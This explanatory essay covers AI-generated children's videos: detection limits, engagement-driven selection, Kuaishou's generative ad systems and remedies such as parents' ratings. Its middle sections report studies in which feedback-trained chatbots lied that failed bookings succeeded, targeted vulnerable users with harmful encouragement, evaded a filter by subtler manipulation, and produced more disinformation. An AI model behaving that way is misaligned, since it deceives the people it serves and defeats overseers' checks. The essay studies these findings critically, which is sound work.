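Parents and campaigners often ask for a filter that removes AI-made videos, but so far software is bad at recognising them. Liu, Luan and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and AI-manipulated videos for *Reality Perception Gap* (2026). When they allowed each detector to wrongly flag only 1% of the real videos, none caught more than 15% of the manipulated ones.

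This is partly because social media platforms compress a video each time somebody reposts it, which erases the faint traces that some detectors rely on. After five rounds of compression, one of the best detectors did little better than guessing. People did no better. When 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged 22 of the clips, they were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip AI-made.

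The test used footage of real scenes, including crime and war, so it doesn't show how well detectors recognise AI-made cartoons. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) concludes that current vision-language models can't reliably detect AI-generated video, and some described the video instead of answering the question. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that people would trust better detectors more, even when the detectors were wrong.

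Knowing whether AI made a video could still help a platform decide what to do with it. Suppose that 5% of children's videos are unsuitable, and that AI origin triples the odds. An AI-made video then has about a 14% chance of being unsuitable. If the platform held videos for review when that chance exceeded 9%, it would hold the AI-made video but show an ordinary one. The reviewer would also know to look for extra legs, changing clothes and misspelled subtitles.

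Knowing whether AI made a video can't settle whether it is suitable, though. A filter for AI-made videos would have the same weakness as Fairplay's proposed bans, and Mi and colleagues point out that many of the risks in CAVSR are not unique to AI. A person has to watch every video on an approved list anyway, so knowing which ones are AI-made mainly helps in deciding which to check most carefully.

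## Would generative systems amplify the failure or fix it?

Generative AI could amplify the failure or fix it, depending on who generates the videos and how they choose between them. It gives a producer or platform many more cartoons to choose from. If they keep the one that holds children's attention best, it may be much worse or much better than a typical cartoon. Nobody knows for certain whether videos that hold attention tend to be good or bad. The closest experiments used text for adults, so they are only indirect evidence about toddlers' cartoons.

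### Who generates the video?

Today, AI-made children's cartoons most commonly come from many independent producers, who each generate and upload their own version of, for example, a pig's visit to the dentist. A recommender that rewards engagement then decides which versions children see. Jo Jo Funland and Adavia Davis's *Minecraft* channels work this way. The producers need very little judgement of their own. According to Stanusch and colleagues, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can research trends, write posts and schedule them from a single prompt.

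A platform could also generate the cartoons itself. If a household watched a lot of pig cartoons, the platform could make a new one for that household, record how long the child watched, and adjust the next one. YouTube's recommender in 2017 could only offer videos that somebody had already made. A generative platform could make whatever it predicted the child would watch, including videos that no producer would have thought of or agreed to make.

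This second arrangement already exists in advertising, where Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has deployed two such systems. Meta's Vibes is a less clear case, because a feed can consist entirely of AI-made videos without the platform tailoring each one to the viewer. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether the TikTok model could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot.

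In the third arrangement, a publisher decides what the dentist cartoon should teach, generates it with AI tools, and releases it only if it meets an editorial standard. The tools for this exist, and some publishers may already work this way. David Lowenstein, a former executive at American public television's PBS Kids, argued for something similar at the Brookings panel in July 2026. He presented it as an opportunity and didn't name a publisher already doing it.

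### Picking the most-watched of 1,000 videos

Some simple statistics show how much the choice of target matters. Give every cartoon two scores, one for attention (how well it holds a child) and one for suitability. Suppose both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, *r*, is positive if videos that hold attention tend to be more suitable, and negative if they tend to be less suitable. Then

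suitability = r × attention + a part unrelated to attention

A feed that picks the most attention-getting of *N* videos has no effect on the unrelated part, which averages zero. So

expected suitability of the winner = r × expected attention of the winner

The winner's expected attention is about 1.5 when *N* is 10 and 3.2 when *N* is 1,000. The table shows the results for a weak correlation in each direction. In the last two columns, the least suitable 5% of all videos count as unsuitable, which is about the share that Papadamou and colleagues found in ordinary children's searches.

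| Videos to pick from | Winner's attention | Suitability if r = −0.3 | Suitability if r = +0.3 | Chance of being unsuitable if r = −0.3 | Chance of being unsuitable if r = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.46 | +0.46 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −0.97 | +0.97 | 24% | 0.3% |

If the correlation is negative, the winning video out of 1,000 is almost five times as likely to be unsuitable as one picked at random, while a positive correlation of the same size makes it far less likely to be unsuitable. The feed and the videos hold attention equally well in both cases, so engagement figures would look the same.

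The effect grows slowly with the number of videos, only about doubling from 10 videos to 1,000. YouTube already had far more than 1,000 children's videos to choose from in 2017, so extra AI-made videos probably change its selection less than you'd expect from their number. They matter more in narrow subjects and in languages with few speakers. They also matter more to individual producers, who can now try far more ideas.

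The older view counts suggest that *r* was around zero or slightly positive for toddlers' videos, since suitable videos had more views than disturbing ones, but this evidence is weak. If *r* is zero, choosing videos by attention leaves suitability unchanged on average.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that may fail. It assumes that *r* is the same for ordinary and extreme videos, but a famous character or a catchy song may help a dull cartoon, while adding more of them crowds out the story. The correlation could then be positive for most videos but negative among the most gripping, which are the ones the feed picks. The calculation also assumes that the videos are independent, but 1,000 near-copies of one nursery rhyme give a feed much less choice than 1,000 different ideas. Finally, it assumes that the feed measures attention accurately. If the feed's measure has a correlation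 of only 0.5 with true attention, and its errors are unrelated to suitability, every change in expected suitability in the table is half as large.

The calculation also assumes a fixed supply of videos. Developers change that supply when they train a generator on audience response, because each round of training makes the model more likely to produce whatever drew the strongest response in the previous round.

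### Training a model to please its audience

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other models played users and gave each answer the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process.

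The chatbot learned to please its users in harmful ways. When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error and rewarded good news. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted permission. Even when only 2% of the simulated users in those conversations would reward such answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and treated everyone else normally.

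This result is worrying for a platform that generates videos for each household. An audit of average viewers could find nothing wrong while the system treated a small group badly. Toddlers also resemble the vulnerable 2% more than the other 98%, since they may keep watching something that is bad for them. Still, the researchers designed the users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users, not how common they are among real people. The models tested are also old by now.

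In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience more directly. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about each news article, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another AI model checked the trained models' output for several kinds of bad behaviour.

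| Social media posts, second version | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contests won against the untrained model | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The best-known number from this experiment is a 188.6% rise in disinformation from Qwen, but the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, so disinformation stayed uncommon. Some of it was also fairly minor. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

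Llama's disinformation fell even as its posts became more popular. In terms of the selection calculation, popularity seems to have correlated positively with accuracy for Llama and negatively for the other model. Llama's result was an exception. El and Zou looked at five kinds of bad behaviour across the three tasks, and training increased it in nine of the ten combinations of behaviour and model, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

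The experiment's main weakness is its simulated audience, which El and Zou checked against real people only for sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That suggests the model had learned something about real tastes, but it doesn't show that real readers would have rewarded the same disinformation.

Meta has run the largest test with real audiences. Its advertising software suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to suggest text that attracts clicks. Meta collected past advertisements that differed only in their text and noted which version had the higher click-through rate. A second model learned from these pairs to score new text. Meta then trained the writing model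 to produce text with high scores, and penalised text that was too long or too far from the model's original style.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this click-trained model or one trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296) and created 18.5% more variations. The result is only moderately strong statistically, but it shows that training on audience response works outside a simulation.

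Jiang and colleagues note that they used clicks because purchases, which are usually what advertisers want, are too rare to learn from easily. YouTube had a similar reason to use watch time. A rise in clicks doesn't show whether the advertisements became less honest. Advertisers read each suggestion and could reject or edit it, a check that a fully automated children's channel lacks.

None of these experiments involved a child or a video. Adults reading text can notice a false claim, and training mostly encouraged verbal faults. A video generator trained on toddlers' viewing might learn nothing worse than bright colours and familiar songs, or it might do more damage than the text models did, because toddlers are less able to object.

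### Videos made to order

By 2026 Kuaishou was using audience response to generate video. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a system that makes advertisements for a platform with more than 400 million daily users. It works roughly like this:

1. Software gives every existing video two sets of codes, one for its content and one for its style.
2. A recommender predicts the codes of a video that a particular viewer would like next.
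3. A language model turns those codes into instructions for each shot, along with details of the product.
4. Three AI agents plan the pictures, sound and effects, and other tools produce the video.
5. The system stores the video and shows it to viewers whose predicted codes match.

Generating a video takes much longer than choosing one, so the system makes most of them in advance. If no existing video matches a viewer's codes, it shows the closest one and queues a matching video to be generated. Several people with similar tastes can therefore see the same video, so the videos are not fully personalised.

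The developers trained the models behind this system with a reward that has roughly this form:

reward = audience response − λ₁ × shortfall in interest match − λ₂ × shortfall in quality

Audience response includes clicks, likes and purchases. It also includes predictions from Kuaishou's ranking software, because real purchases are rare. A shortfall is how far a video falls below a minimum standard, and it is zero if the video meets it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ change during training to keep the system to the standards. "Quality" here means attractive pictures, smooth movement, and fitting sound and effects. A well-drawn cartoon of a pig being tortured could score highly on quality, because the formula has no term for suitability.

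In live tests, the whole system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% compared with Kuaishou's previous recommender. The new codes alone raised it by 0.90% before the system generated any videos, so generation and the accompanying training added about 1%. That gain is modest, but it could be worth a lot of money on a platform of this size.

A second Kuaishou system, described in *MAPS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on the script. One agent writes a profile of the viewer from their viewing history, another writes an advertisement script to suit the profile, and a third has a video generator produce it. After the advertisement has been shown, a fourth agent checks how long it played and whether viewers liked it, commented or bought something. It then decides whether the profile or the script was at fault and requests a small change, such as a stronger opening if the first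 was weak.

This system raised click-through rates by 2.87% and revenue per user by 9.85% in one part of Kuaishou's advertising business, compared with a recommender that picked from a fixed stock of videos. In training, rules and an AI judge scored the scriptwriter's output, with 40% of the reward for matching the viewer's profile, 30% for describing the product accurately, and 30% for a complete and consistent script. The training did not use clicks directly.

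Both systems make advertisements, and the example viewer in Cheng and colleagues' paper is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care. Neither shows what would happen if a platform used such a system to make cartoons for toddlers. But little in their design depends on the viewer being an adult. With a two-year-old, the fourth agent in MAPS would have hardly any information except how long the video played, and it would make repairs to keep the child watching.

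*NextAds* (2026) takes the idea further by demonstrating generated advertisements that appear inside longer videos and match the surrounding scenes. YouTube's ban on personalised advertising in "Made for Kids" videos should keep such advertisements out of correctly labelled cartoons, but it would not help much when a toddler watches unlabelled videos on a parent's account.

### Rules inside the generator

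The same technology could make some of today's faults much rarer. A video generator could put seat belts on children in cars unless the producer asked otherwise, and compare each picture with the script before finishing the video. The producer of the car song probably just never checked for seat belts. Better generators should also remove some of the distorted bodies that Mi and colleagues found, without any new rules.

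Wang and colleagues' results give some reason to think that one system can be trained for both accuracy and appeal. After they trained the scriptwriter, an AI judge's scores for the system's videos rose from 8.7 to 9.8 out of 10 for accuracy about the product, and from 7.6 to 8.9 for matching the viewer. A children's version could reward correct spelling and safe behaviour instead. However, an AI judge also supplied part of the training reward, so the scriptwriter may partly have learned to write scripts that such judges score highly.

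Cheng and colleagues' formula suggests another way to do it. Giving suitability a small weight in the system's target doesn't help if attention can always outweigh it. A minimum standard is stronger because the penalty for missing it can keep rising until the system meets it. Kuaishou uses minimum standards for quality and interest match. A children's platform could add one for suitability, but it would need a reliable way to score suitability.

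The main objection to rules in the generator is that producers can choose another generator. Anyone can download and retrain Qwen and Llama, as El and Zou did. Somebody who wants a bloody counterfeit of *Peppa Pig* can use a video model without restrictions, or draw the needle by hand. Rules in popular tools would therefore prevent careless videos more effectively than deliberate Elsagate videos. That would still be a large improvement, since most AI slop for children seems to be careless.

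### Checking every video

Software can now check a short video for less than a cent, so a platform could afford to screen every video before a child sees it. In 2017 no one could buy a program that could look at a cartoon and answer questions about it. Today's models still miss many faults, and their errors are only part of the difficulty.

A feed that picks videos by attention can offset some of a filter's benefit. With the error rates of the TikTok screening program, about 0.2% of the videos that pass would be unsuitable. But children mostly watch what the feed promotes. If *r* is −0.3 and the feed picks the most attention-getting of 1,000 screened videos, that video has about a 1.2% chance of being unsuitable, six times the average for screened videos. This assumes that the program misses gripping videos no more often than dull ones.

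Producers can also adapt to the filter. Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some cases. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. A producer could similarly keep changing a rejected cartoon until it passed. Human checks on a random sample of approved videos could catch some of these cartoons, and penalising the whole channel would make repeated attempts riskier.

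### Cheaper production for everyone

Good producers can use these tools too. Lowenstein told the Brookings audience that AI could put an educational programme into dozens of languages, adapt it for children with disabilities and let its makers try out ideas quickly. He didn't give any costs, but suppose an episode costs $20,000, with $12,000 spent on animation and $8,000 on research, writing and testing. If AI cut the animation cost by 90%, the episode would cost $9,200. At $1 per thousand views, it would need 9.2 million views to break even instead of 20 million.

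Careless producers save a much larger share of their costs, because AI does little to reduce the cost of thinking about what a three-year-old needs, and they never paid for that. If their costs fall from $1,000 for a costumed skit to $1 for an automated clip, the good episode goes from costing 20 times as much as its competitor to costing 9,200 times as much.

Translations can break even more easily. If a publisher has already paid for the research, and a version in another language costs $500 including a check by a native speaker, it needs 500,000 views to break even. A hundred thousand children could provide those by watching it five times each. For small languages, this may be the most useful thing generative AI offers, because the worst outcome for children who speak them is having almost nothing good to watch.

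But cheaper production doesn't change what the feed rewards. In *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*, Mehrotra (2026) reports that Meta attributed an increase in time spent on Instagram to better AI recommendations. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system for choosing video notifications. Its engineers found that training on clicks alone led to clickbait, so they also rewarded what users watched after clicking. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, but it didn't protect toddlers. In a feed like this, a publisher who saves $10,800 on an episode has a reason to spend some of it on effects that hold children's attention, such as sparkles.

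### Asking the parents

A platform could instead train its ranking, or its generator, on what caregivers think of the videos. Parents wouldn't have to be perfect judges. Suppose their ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with suitability and no other connection with attention, and that *r* is again −0.3. If the feed ranks by the sum of attention and the parents' rating, with equal weight on each, the correlation between its score and suitability is

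(−0.3 + 0.6) / √(2 − 0.36) = 0.23

The winner of 1,000 videos would then have an expected suitability of +0.76 instead of −0.97. Ranking by the ratings alone would raise it to +1.9. But if the ratings had less than half the weight of attention, the winner would still be less suitable than average. A platform could announce that it uses parents' ratings while giving them too little weight to bring the winner up to average.

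Companies and researchers are starting to build feeds that follow what people say they want. In October 2026 Facebook invited users to direct their feeds with written prompts, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). A parent could presumably ask for slow stories about animals. *Compass* (2026) tested a feed that matched videos to what people said they wanted to see more of or avoid. This feed stayed close to their stated wishes from the start, while the comparison feed moved towards them gradually. The trial had only 15 participants and 62 sessions, so it shows that such a feed is possible but shows little about how well it would work for millions of families.

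Parents may not give useful ratings, though, if they haven't watched the videos or mainly value the quiet while their child watches. Williams and colleagues point out that people often judge a system by short-term results and can't see everything it has done, and both problems apply here. A generator trained on parents' approval might learn to begin every cartoon with an alphabet lesson and fill the rest with whatever holds the child's attention. Platforms could reduce this risk by asking parents about randomly chosen scenes from the middle of a video.

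Parents with the least time would also have the least influence over the feed. Jenny Radesky told the Brookings panel that children from lower-income families, and those without good childcare, were more likely to watch YouTube regularly and watched it for longer. In an analysis she hadn't yet published, video quality was lowest for Black families, slightly higher for Hispanic families and highest for white families. She blamed the recommendations more than the parents' choices. If well-off parents supplied most of the ratings, the feed might serve their children best. A platform could pay a representative group of caregivers to rate videos, which would also give it more careful answers.

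### Learning goals before scripts

*Sesame Street* has used a different approach for more than 50 years. Lowenstein explained that writers and producers work as equal partners with educators, researchers and developmental psychologists. Before anyone writes a script, they agree on what the children should understand or be able to do afterwards. They then show unfinished versions to children and change the programme if the children get confused, lose interest or don't learn what the team intended. PBS Kids adopted the same method.

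For the dentist cartoon, the goal might be for a child to be able to name two things that happen at a check-up and to be less worried about going. The team could show a rough version to 20 three-year-olds and ask them what the dentist did. If the children remembered only the drill, which watch time would not show, the team would rewrite the scene.

Generative AI suits this method because it makes drafts cheap to produce. Suppose the test results correlate at 0.5 with how much children will learn from the finished cartoon. A team that can afford two drafts and picks the better one gains about 0.28 standard deviations of learning on average, while a team that tests ten and picks the best gains 0.77. The same selection process could make an engagement-driven feed worse, but here the team selects for learning.

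Testing would then be the expensive part. Testing ten drafts with 20 children each requires 200 children, their parents' consent and people who know how to talk to three-year-olds. A producer may be tempted to use simulated children instead, as El and Zou used simulated readers, but nobody could be sure that they would get confused in the same places as real children. Lowenstein spent years at PBS Kids and now advises PBS, so he has an interest in presenting the method favourably, and he gave no figures for its results. Even so, it is hard to argue against checking whether children understood a programme.

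Lowenstein values engagement because children can't learn from a lesson they don't watch. At PBS Kids he wanted both engagement and learning, and he thinks companies will build for children's development if someone rewards them for it. A public broadcaster can do this with its own app, where a good cartoon doesn't have to compete with channels like Jo Jo Funland, but YouTube would have to change what it rewards.

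Rachel Franz of Fairplay doubts that platforms will do this voluntarily. She supports the proposed Kids Online Safety Act in the United States and similar laws that would make companies consider children's interests when they design a product. Such a duty could apply to all three ways of generating videos, but a court would have to decide what it requires of a recommender. A platform could meet a vague duty by adding a warning or a timer without changing its ranking. A stricter law could require the platform to test its recommendations for young children on real families and show that they are better than a random choice from the same videos.
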